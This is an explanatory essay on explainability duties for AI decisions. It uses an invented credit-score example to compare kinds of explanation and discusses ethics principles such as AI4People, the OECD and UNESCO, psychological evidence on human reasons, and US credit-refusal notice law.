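# Explainable AI as a Governance Principle: What a Duty to Explain Requires and Why It Is Hard to Define

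## What it means to explain a decision made by a machine

Explainable AI is the effort to make the decisions of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. Brand and Nannini (2023) point out in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that machine-learning researchers use the phrase to mean a toolkit of technical methods, while policymakers use it to mean a mechanism for auditing algorithms. The difference matters because legislators, regulators and armed forces now write explanation duties, which are legal or ethical requirements to tell someone how or why a system reached a decision. A system is explainable if someone can explain its decisions to a given person for a given purpose. Every explanation duty therefore raises the questions of to whom the decision-maker owes an explanation, what it must contain, and how the recipient could tell that it is true.

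In ordinary speech, almost any clarifying information counts as an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines the word more narrowly for legal use, as a description of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion, in terms a person can follow. An explanation should help an observer answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases got different decisions or two different cases got the same one.

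They also asked when society expects an explanation, since explaining takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They concluded that people generally expect an explanation when the decision affects somebody else, when it would be useful to know of an error, and when there is some reason to suspect one. The last condition can be hard to meet for automated decisions, because people who cannot inspect the system may have no reason to suspect an error until they receive the explanation.

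*Position* (2026), which draws on a survey of researchers and practitioners, reports that there is still no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. Even within one popular family of methods, the 24 mentions it counted covered 16 different techniques.

### Four explanations of one refusal

A simple invented credit score illustrates the differences. A bank awards points for income, payment history and length of credit history, adds them up, and lends to anyone with at least 600. It refuses a loan to an applicant who scores 550.

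| Factor | Maximum points | Applicant's points | Points missing | Points that would alone have reversed the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 250 | 180 | 70 | 230 |
| Payment history | 300 | 220 | 80 | 270 |
| Length of credit history | 300 | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 550 | 300 | |

The bank could give the applicant **the full formula**, which consists of the rules for turning a person's circumstances into points, adding up the points, and the pass mark. The applicant could then recompute the 550 and work out the result for anyone else. Strictly, the formula describes the system and not this one decision, but in a model this small the decision follows from it by addition.

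The bank could instead send **a list of main reasons**, such as "length of credit history; payment history". It compares the applicant with a reference case, here a person with full marks, and lists the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. A different reference case may change the order of the reasons.

**A feature attribution** gives each input a number for its share in the result. This applicant's score of 550 is 300 points below the maximum of 850, and the inputs' shares of that difference are −70, −80 and −150. Length of credit history accounts for half of the gap, although across all applicants it can contribute no more than payment history. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, warns that readers easily confuse an input's general weight with its share in a single decision, as when a model gives income half the weight in general but credit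 history decides a particular case. Subtraction works here only because the points add up. For models whose inputs interact, researchers use more complex rules to divide up the result, such as Shapley values.

**A counterfactual explanation** states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer. In the invented score, 230 points for income, 270 for payment history or 200 for length of credit history would have reversed the refusal if everything else had stayed the same. All three explanations are true, because each change adds the missing 50 points. Smaller rises in two factors, such as to 205 for income and 245 for payment history, would also have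 reversed it.

Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and suggest that giving several diverse ones will often help more than giving only the one with the smallest change. Someone still has to choose which to give, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, see considerable power in that choice. Lists of reasons and counterfactuals both leave out most of the model, so a lender can choose what to disclose to suit its own interests. The two also serve different purposes, since a list of reasons identifies an applicant's worst deficiencies, while a counterfactual shows where the applicant narrowly fell short.

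A change in a feature also does not always correspond to something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who takes a better-paid job on a lender's advice, which resets their length of employment. The model also counts length of employment, so the extra income may not be enough. In the invented score, the applicant can do little to lengthen a credit history except wait.

### Whether the explanation is true

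The points table is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. An applicant who has the table and the underlying data can check all four explanations by hand. If the bank replaces the table with a neural network that takes in hundreds of inputs, nobody can follow the calculation. The bank then needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. One such method, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained.

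*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the process that produced the decision, from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces the reader. An explanation based on the points table had both, but an explanation of a network's decision can have one without the other. Most applicants will find "Your credit history is too short" plausible, whether the network relied on that or on their postcode.

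Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do well by trusting the answers with highlighted words, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

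Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the recipient does not know which ones. Even a model that agrees closely can misrepresent how the original reaches its predictions. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data. A second model could reproduce its predictions quite accurately from race, and so yield the explanation that a person will be arrested "because they are black". That explanation would be false, because the original model does not use race in its calculation.

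Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious about that remedy and more lenient towards approximation. They write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify like any other. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask instead for explanations that are faithful enough for a certain task or a certain group of similar cases. For a legal duty, faithfulness for similar cases is the important measure, because a refused applicant gains little from a method that is reliable on average if nobody can say how reliable it is for applicants of that kind.

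Rudin uses the term "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. If the bank kept the points table secret, it would be a black box to the applicant, even though a schoolchild could do the sums. Publishing the table would solve that problem, but publishing the millions of numbers inside a large neural network would not help most readers understand it. Opacity also depends on who is looking, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definition of a black-box model.

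American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool whose workings are secret, to predict rearrest. Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does, so that level of accuracy does not require a black box.

Traceability is less demanding than interpretability or faithfulness. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. For the refused applicant, that would mean a log with the version of the score, the credit file behind the 220 points and the name of whoever approved the pass mark. A neural network's decisions can be logged in the same way, though the log would not show why the network weighed the inputs as it did. Some engineering standards require more. *From Traceability to Justifiability*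 (2026) cites one definition under which each element of a software product should establish "its reason for existing", and objects that none of the instruments it examined settles whether a record meets that requirement.

### Explaining and justifying

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation gives the main factors that led to the decision, and a justification adds why the decision is right and just. An applicant who has the whole formula behind a credit decision may still ask why length of credit history should count for more than income, and cannot find the reason in the formula.

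Machine learning widens the gap between describing a rule and judging it. Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a model can be perfectly readable and still rest on a statistical pattern that makes no sense to anyone. They call such a model nonintuitive, as opposed to inscrutable. People usually judge a rule by intuition once it has been described to them. This works for rules that are obviously good or bad but fails for those that are merely strange, which are often the ones that make machine learning valuable. Selbst and Barocas would therefore have developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Princeton CITP's blog post *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?* (2017) also keeps separate problems apart, sorting demands for explanation into four different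 complaints.

Górski thinks a credit applicant should get the kind of explanation that parties expect from a judge, which is the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a record of which neurons fired during deliberation. However, a bank's lawyers could write a well-argued justification that has no connection with the calculation, and it would be plausible without being faithful. Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both the legal justification and the technical account, and the technical account is needed to show whether the justification matches the calculation.

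Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that machine-made explanations can serve the same purposes as legal reasons. They find that giving reasons in law has four functions: it makes decisions better and more just, supports due process, respects the people on both sides as autonomous agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on the pressure of having to give reasons. An official who must write reasons slows down and may think again, but a program that produces them after a model's calculation puts no such pressure on anyone. In their view, machine-made explanations can only strengthen authority, which a persuasive falsehood does just as well. The argument is strongest where software generates explanations case by case. It is weaker against the points table, because people at the bank chose the 600 and a regulator can make them defend it.

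### Purposes and audiences

What an explanation should contain depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. For the invented score, the main purposes would call for the following.

| Purpose | Who asks | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting the decision | Applicant or lawyer | Evidence that the refusal was wrong |
| Correcting data | Applicant | The recorded facts behind the 180, 220 and 150 points |
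| Changing one's behaviour | Applicant | A feasible way to gain 50 points, and a pass mark that stays put |
| Auditing | Regulator or internal auditor | The formula, and results for many applicants |
| Assigning responsibility | Court or management | Records of who chose the factors and approved the pass mark |
| Deciding whether to rely on the score | Loan officer | How often the score is wrong, and what it leaves out |

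Changing one's behaviour and contesting a decision are both ways to seek a loan, but they start from opposite assumptions. Advice on how to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse, assumes that the refusal was correct, while a challenge assumes that it may be mistaken (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). Suppose the bank has entered a stranger's late payments in the applicant's file, and the true payment history is worth 280 points. The correct total is 610, and the bank should have lent. All three counterfactuals remain true of the score the bank calculated, but none of them reveals the mistake. An applicant who followed one of them would even try to improve a payment record that is already good enough.

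Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would give people grounds to contest decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find that counterfactuals are inefficient at exposing errors in data or computation. They add that developers and institutions have to show that a model as a whole is reliable, but a person who contests a single decision has to find the error. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals and LIME can show at most that a model errs somewhere near the applicant's case. They argue that there are stronger grounds for reversal: wrong data, overlooked facts that would outweigh the rest, and disagreement among models that the evidence supports equally well.

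Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The limit matters to lenders because, as Barocas and colleagues note, enough answers of this kind would reveal the model.

Data errors are a significant concern because COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

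The audiences for explanations differ as much as the purposes do. *GFGE* (2026) proposes a division in which a developer may want to inspect data quality, a specialist may ask whether a prediction fits what the field knows, and the affected person may ask what could change the outcome. Output made for developers serves other audiences poorly. Górski reports that lawyers who received passages of text with the most influential fragments marked were unsure how to interpret them, since they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

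Officials deciding how far to rely on a score may most need to know what it leaves out. COMPAS, for example, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this.

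## The proposal to make explicability a principle of AI ethics

In 2018 a committee of twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed making explicability a principle of AI ethics. The committee, part of the European institute Atomium-EISMD's AI4People initiative, compared six sets of principles from other bodies, including a House of Lords committee in the UK and the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. The six sets contained 47 principles, many of which matched the four that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) argued that AI also needed a fifth, explicability.

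Explicability combines intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" All six documents referred to a need of this kind, under names such as transparency, intelligibility and accountability.

Floridi and colleagues thought that the other four principles depended on explicability. People have to understand what a system does before they can tell whether it does good or harm. To decide freely whether to delegate a decision, they need to know how the system would act in their place. Justice requires that someone be held accountable for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why it happened.

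An organisation can provide one half of explicability without the other. A bank that publishes the points table from the invented credit score has made the score intelligible, even if nobody at the bank answers for it. If a bank instead uses an unreadable neural network and names a director responsible for it, it has provided accountability without intelligibility. Both banks could claim some progress towards explicability, but the applicant would receive very different things from each.

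Floridi and colleagues also recommended giving people access to "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how AI reaches socially significant decisions. They expected industries to need their own frameworks for this, but did not explain how to establish that an explanation was factual. They suggested that companies might have to disclose sensitive commercial information in court cases. Where disclosure would be too risky, companies could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

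### How the wording changed

The idea soon reached European policy. The European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group on AI published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group, which included Floridi, named explicability as one of four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. It also acknowledged that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, it wrote, other measures may be necessary, such as traceability, auditing and open communication about what the system can do, so a developer could keep good records in place of an explanation.

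A month later, the members of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a principle of "transparency and explainability". UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. None of these texts is legally binding, unlike the EU's later AI Act.

| Text | What people should receive | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| AI4People, 2018 | "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process" | Applies to "socially significant decisions" |
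| EU expert group, 2019 | Decisions "explainable to those directly and indirectly affected" | "to the extent possible" |
| OECD, 2019 | "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" | "appropriate to the context" |
| UNESCO, 2021 | "the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms" | "appropriate to the context and impact" |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Plain information on data sources, "factors, processes and/or logic" | "where feasible and useful" |

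Under the OECD's 2019 wording, people could use plain information about the factors and the logic behind an outcome to challenge it. The current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) moves that information to a separate clause about understanding the output, and only that clause includes the words "where feasible and useful". People who suffer an adverse outcome should still receive information that enables them to challenge it, but the clause on challenges no longer specifies what information. The list of things to explain is also longer, but "and/or" lets a company choose among them.

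The OECD commentary *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* gives reasons for flexibility. A model with few enough variables for people to understand may be less accurate, and explanations can threaten privacy or security and burden small companies. The commentary suggests that a company could provide the main factors, the determinant factors, the data or logic behind the outcome, or the reason why similar-looking cases came out differently. All four explanations of the invented refusal would fit on that list.

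UNESCO's members went further in some respects. They wanted a meaningful explanation to accompany any decision unless its effects are temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. They also wanted people to be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. Where human rights are under serious threat, transparency may require sharing code or datasets, which the OECD does not generally expect. But none of these texts specifies how an applicant, or anyone else, could check that the reasons given were the ones the system had used.

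### Whether the principle is misdirected

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that principles of explicability attach the requirement to AI systems when it should attach to particular decisions. A parent may reasonably ask a daughter why she hit her brother, but has no moral complaint if she cannot say why she started dancing. The need for an explanation depends on whether the action can cause harm, and Robbins thinks the same applies to AI. If the drafters of such a principle limit it to decisions that significantly affect people, they are specifying which decisions need explanations, and the principle is no longer about AI.

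This is a good objection to a principle that covers every AI system, but Floridi and colleagues had already limited their recommendation to socially significant decisions. It also makes sense to mention AI even if the duty is the same for everyone, because a bank that replaces a loan officer with a neural network loses the person it could have asked for reasons. Robbins accepts this point and concludes, more strictly than most of the drafters did, that nobody should use opaque machine learning to make a decision that requires an explanation.

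Robbins worries that a general principle would also block useful systems that pose little risk, such as software that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. Robbins reports that it recognises 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins writes that the software cannot cause harm, since an operator would have missed the same cases without it, but concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and overlook cases they would have recognised alone. A trial could measure that effect without explaining the software's alarms, so the example still supports the view that testing matters more than explanation for some systems.

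Software that classifies moles as malignant or harmless is a harder case. Robbins argues that dermatologists cannot fully describe what a malignant mole looks like either, and that the software outperforms them. But it performs poorly on dark skin. Robbins treats this as a problem of accuracy, not explanation, and is right that comparing results by skin colour would reveal it. Still, a false reassurance can be more serious than an unnecessary biopsy, and a patient with dark skin has good reason to want to know about the weakness beforehand. The OECD's current principle covers this kind of information under a system's "capabilities and limitations".

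The "catch" in Robbins's title is a dilemma. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mainly Black neighbourhood. A bank employee can reject that explanation only if they know that height and race are unacceptable considerations. But Robbins argues that if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, such as the ratio of debt to savings, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning.

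The argument has a gap, because people can know which factors are acceptable without knowing the rule for combining them. A bank may be confident that income and payment history are relevant without knowing how much weight to give each, or whether a missed payment matters less for someone with a high income. Machine learning can estimate those weights from past loans. The result may be a short table that people can read, so the choice is not limited to rules written by people and models that nobody understands. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones.

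Some of the dilemma remains. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not tell from the explanation whether this was a medical discovery or an error, and would have to investigate. The explanation might accurately describe how the model reached the diagnosis and still not justify it.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Another argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) objects to the older expectation that expert systems should justify their recommendations by causal knowledge and the principles of their field, because medicine itself often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Where causal knowledge is this incomplete,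 London argues, explaining results can matter less than producing them and verifying their accuracy. A hospital that chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain could harm its patients.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it first seems. A doctor may be unable to explain how lithium acts on the brain, but can explain that they prescribed it because the patient has bipolar disorder and trials have found that lithium helps. With a black-box diagnosis, the doctor could say how often the system is right about similar patients, but not what in this patient's scan led to the diagnosis.

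London's alternative also depends on verifying results. A biopsy can show whether a suspected tumour was malignant, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it has much weaker evidence that its refusals are accurate.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, accepts that people can use a pill whose mechanism is unknown, provided it is safe and effective and they know when to take it. Cheon argues that decisions about people are different because those affected expect fairness as well as reliability. On this view, trust requires both competence and responsiveness, meaning that the people behind a system take account of the interests of those who depend on it. Cheon nonetheless agrees that accuracy can outweigh explicability in medical diagnosis, where an error may be severe, so the disagreement with London is more about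 decisions on loans and parole than about medical diagnosis.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, also defend interpretability in medicine. They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. The strength of this argument depends on how doctors behave. The argument also gives designers an incentive to make explanations plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

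### A principle, or something that follows from one

Philosophers also disagree about whether explicability is an ethical principle. People value justice and the avoidance of harm for their own sake, whereas Floridi and colleagues valued explicability largely because it helps people apply the other principles. *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021) discusses whether explicability is a free-standing principle, something the original four already cover, or an independent value.

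In *Should Explainability Be a Fifth Ethical Principle in AI Ethics?*, Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023) agree that explainability is an important demand but deny that it is an ethical principle. They think it gives people knowledge they need to apply ethical principles, and that those principles can require it.

Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, replies that the critics expect too much of a principle. In the original theory behind the four bioethical principles, each principle falls between general moral norms and the practical requirements of medicine. Explicability can occupy the same position, linking technical demands on AI to the moral theories that justify them, so it can count as a principle even if it serves other principles.

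Calling explicability a principle matters in practice if it affects who has to justify an exception. Cheon describes it as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless there is good enough reason to override it. A hospital that wanted to use an inexplicable system would then have to justify doing so, for example by showing that the system was more accurate. Someone who thinks explanations matter only when they serve another principle could instead ask the patient to show first what good an explanation would do. Cheon also lists privacy, efficiency and fairness as grounds for an exception. Fairness can be a reason because a simple model may rely on inputs that closely track race or gender. To settle such conflicts, Cheon suggests only careful judgement in context and the consent of those affected.

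Cheon bases the duty to explain on two grounds, trust and autonomy, and each implies a different recipient. The trust-based duty is owed to people subject to a decision, who need to know whether their trust is warranted. The autonomy-based duty is owed to people who use the system, such as judges or loan officers, who need to understand enough to accept or reject its recommendation. Robbins considers only the second group the proper audience. A patient cannot assess a heat map of a brain scan, and a loan applicant may not know whether a given debt-to-income ratio justifies a refusal.

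Cheon answers that applicants may need background knowledge as well as an explanation, but that they still need the explanation. An applicant may also know things the loan officer does not, and is the person most likely to notice if the debt figure belongs to somebody else.

Basing a duty to explain on trust makes faithfulness essential. Cheon separates trust from trustworthiness and wants people to trust a system only where it deserves it. A false but convincing explanation would increase trust without making it any more deserved, so the duty has to include some way of telling true explanations from false ones, which Cheon does not provide.

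### The double standard

A sceptic could object that people cannot meet such a test either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs, aims and considerations. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should work at the same level and need not describe the system's internal design.

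Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a mock consumer survey in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

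In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students memorised pairs of words and then named various types of product. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across all the pairs, such cues doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and offer reasons that seem likely, much as an outside observer would.

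In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would defend a choice they had never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the detection rate to no more than 26%. Some participants justified their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

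These were quick decisions with little at stake, and there was no real difference between the stockings. A judge who spends days on a written judgment may explain the decision more accurately. Still, the experiments show that a sincere, specific and plausible reason can be false, and that the person who gives it may be unable to tell. A rule that demanded explanations from machines because people always know their own reasons would be based on a false assumption.

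Adams gives a different reason for treating human and AI decisions differently, arguing that the social environment can explain human decisions but not AI decisions. A doctor's choice of drug, for instance, may make sense in the light of medical training, hospital guidelines and common practice. This seems right for typical decisions, but those factors would not reveal whether a particular doctor had taken a patient's pain less seriously because of the patient's race.

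Institutions can check the reasons people give. A lawyer can question an official under oath and compare the answers with notes and emails from the time. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons do not support it. Officials who give a reason in one case also come under pressure to apply it in the next, and may lose their reputation or their job if they do not, so a reason that began as a rationalisation can start to guide later decisions. A software-generated explanation of a neural network's decision does not change how the network makes later ones. If a bank tells a refused applicant that their credit history is too short, its network does not weigh credit history any differently for the next applicant. A court can question the people who built or bought the network, but they may not know why it refused the first applicant.

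Auditors can also test models in ways that they cannot test people. An auditor can resubmit an application with only the postcode changed, and repeat this thousands of times, whereas a loan officer cannot forget an application and decide it afresh. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the influence of position only across a group of shoppers, but an auditor can look for the influence of a postcode on a single refusal. This requires access to the model, which a refused applicant seldom has.

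## Refusal notices in United States credit law

In 1976, more than forty years before the AI4People committee proposed its principle, the United States Congress required lenders to explain their refusals. It added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the Act, legislators and judges expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. They also expected that applicants would learn how to improve their chances and could have mistakes corrected.

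The duty applies when a lender refuses credit, closes an account, declines to raise a credit limit or worsens the terms of an existing account. It applies equally whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can give its reasons straight away or invite the applicant to ask for them, as in the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022). If the lender invites a request, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

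### What the lender has to write

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank in the invented example therefore could not explain its refusal by saying that the applicant scored 550 and needed 600.

The official commentary on this part of the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is more precise than any of the ethics codes. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Each reason must describe a factor the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose relevance is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. However, the lender need not describe how or why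 a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

When a lender decides in stages, the commentary also requires the reasons to come from the stage at which the application failed, whether that was the scoring or a loan officer's later review. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

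Lenders can use the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, one of which has a checklist of common reasons, such as "length of employment". Proper use of the form satisfies the rule, but ticking the closest box does not if the lender relied on a different factor. For instance, a lender that considers only references from banks should replace the form's "insufficient credit references" with "insufficient bank references". The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a letter for refusals based on a points score, includes a sentence about not scoring enough points, but the lender still has to give specific reasons.

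A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to anyone who refuses a person because of a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with its "key factors", which the statute defines as all the elements that lowered the score, in order of their effect (CFPB, 2024). The list generally stops at four, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the person's credit report. Because key factors explain a score and the reasons under ECOA explain a decision, a lender cannot substitute one for the other. For example, a lender may refuse someone with an excellent credit score because their income is too low for the loan.

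### Two accurate lists for one refusal

The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons from a points score. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the bank in the invented example has recorded the following averages.

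| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 180 | 190 | 10 | 230 | 50 |
| Payment history | 220 | 250 | 30 | 235 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 165 | 15 | 175 | 25 |
| Total | 550 | 605 | 55 | 640 | 90 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest short on payment history, then length of credit history, then income. Comparing the applicant with all applicants reverses the order to income, length of credit history, then payment history. Both lists are accurate, but if the bank gives only two reasons, it will leave out income under the first method and payment history under the second.

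The order changes because the two groups differ. In this example, people who barely pass tend to have modest incomes and good payment records, so the applicant's income is almost normal for that group. The earlier comparison with full marks put length of credit history first. The bank probably could not use that comparison here, because the commentary allows other methods only if they produce results substantially similar to those of one of the two methods it describes.

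Neither list shows what would have been enough for approval. If the applicant matched the barely successful group on payment history, the total would rise to 580 and the bank would still refuse. Matching the average of all applicants on income would add the missing 50 points, but only by coincidence. The bank also does not have to disclose which comparison it used, so an applicant who reads "income" cannot tell whether their income was low for a successful applicant or for applicants in general.

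### When factors interact

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but in many machine-learning models a factor's effect depends on other factors. Suppose a model deducts 60 points from applicants who have both a recent missed payment and a short credit history, but nothing from those who have only one of these. An applicant with both would regain all 60 points by fixing either problem, so each seems responsible for the whole deduction. But an applicant with neither would lose nothing by acquiring just one, so each also seems harmless. Shapley values assign 30 points to each problem, which is a reasonable convention, although the model contains no 30-point deduction for either.

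Lenders that use such models therefore need a tool to produce the numbers that a points table provides automatically, and must then translate the results into "reason codes", the short phrases that appear on notices. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes this translation as often automated but dependent on each lender's judgement about what to disclose. An older model might have had one input for late mortgage payments, while a newer one may have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

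Grouping can change which reason comes first. If those three inputs each lower an applicant's score by 8 points and low income lowers it by 10, income is the main reason. If the lender combines the three inputs into late payment, that group lowers the score by 24 points and becomes the main reason. Blattner and Spiess also ask how much information is lost when a lender compresses hundreds or thousands of inputs into four codes.

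### The bureau's guidance on complex models

In 2020 the CFPB wrote in a blog post that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" that could accommodate AI, according to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). The CFPB's circular of May 2022 was stricter. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own methods is no defense. Robbins had reached much the same conclusion on ethical grounds.

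In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Blattner and Spiess point out that the bureau did not specify how to validate them.

A second circular, from September 2023, concerned lenders that used the sample checklist with complex models. If a model refused someone because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thought the profession was related to future income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines because of behaviour such as shopping at pawn shops and night clubs.

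The circulars were statements of policy and created no legal obligations. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The statute, the regulation and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) described the duty in those terms in August 2026 and maintained that the withdrawn guidance had stated the law accurately. But the withdrawal included the footnote about validation, so a regulator who wants a lender to test its explanation tool must now base that demand on the general duty of accuracy.

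The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, but not its rules on giving reasons. It issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation now states that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

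The change on disparate impact still affects what notices can achieve. A notice may help to expose a lender that treats women differently from men with the same finances, but it cannot show that a neutral factor such as length of credit history excludes one group more than another. Someone has to compare results for many applicants to discover that. Regulators now have less reason to do so under ECOA, although the Supreme Court has confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

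### How well the tools find the reasons

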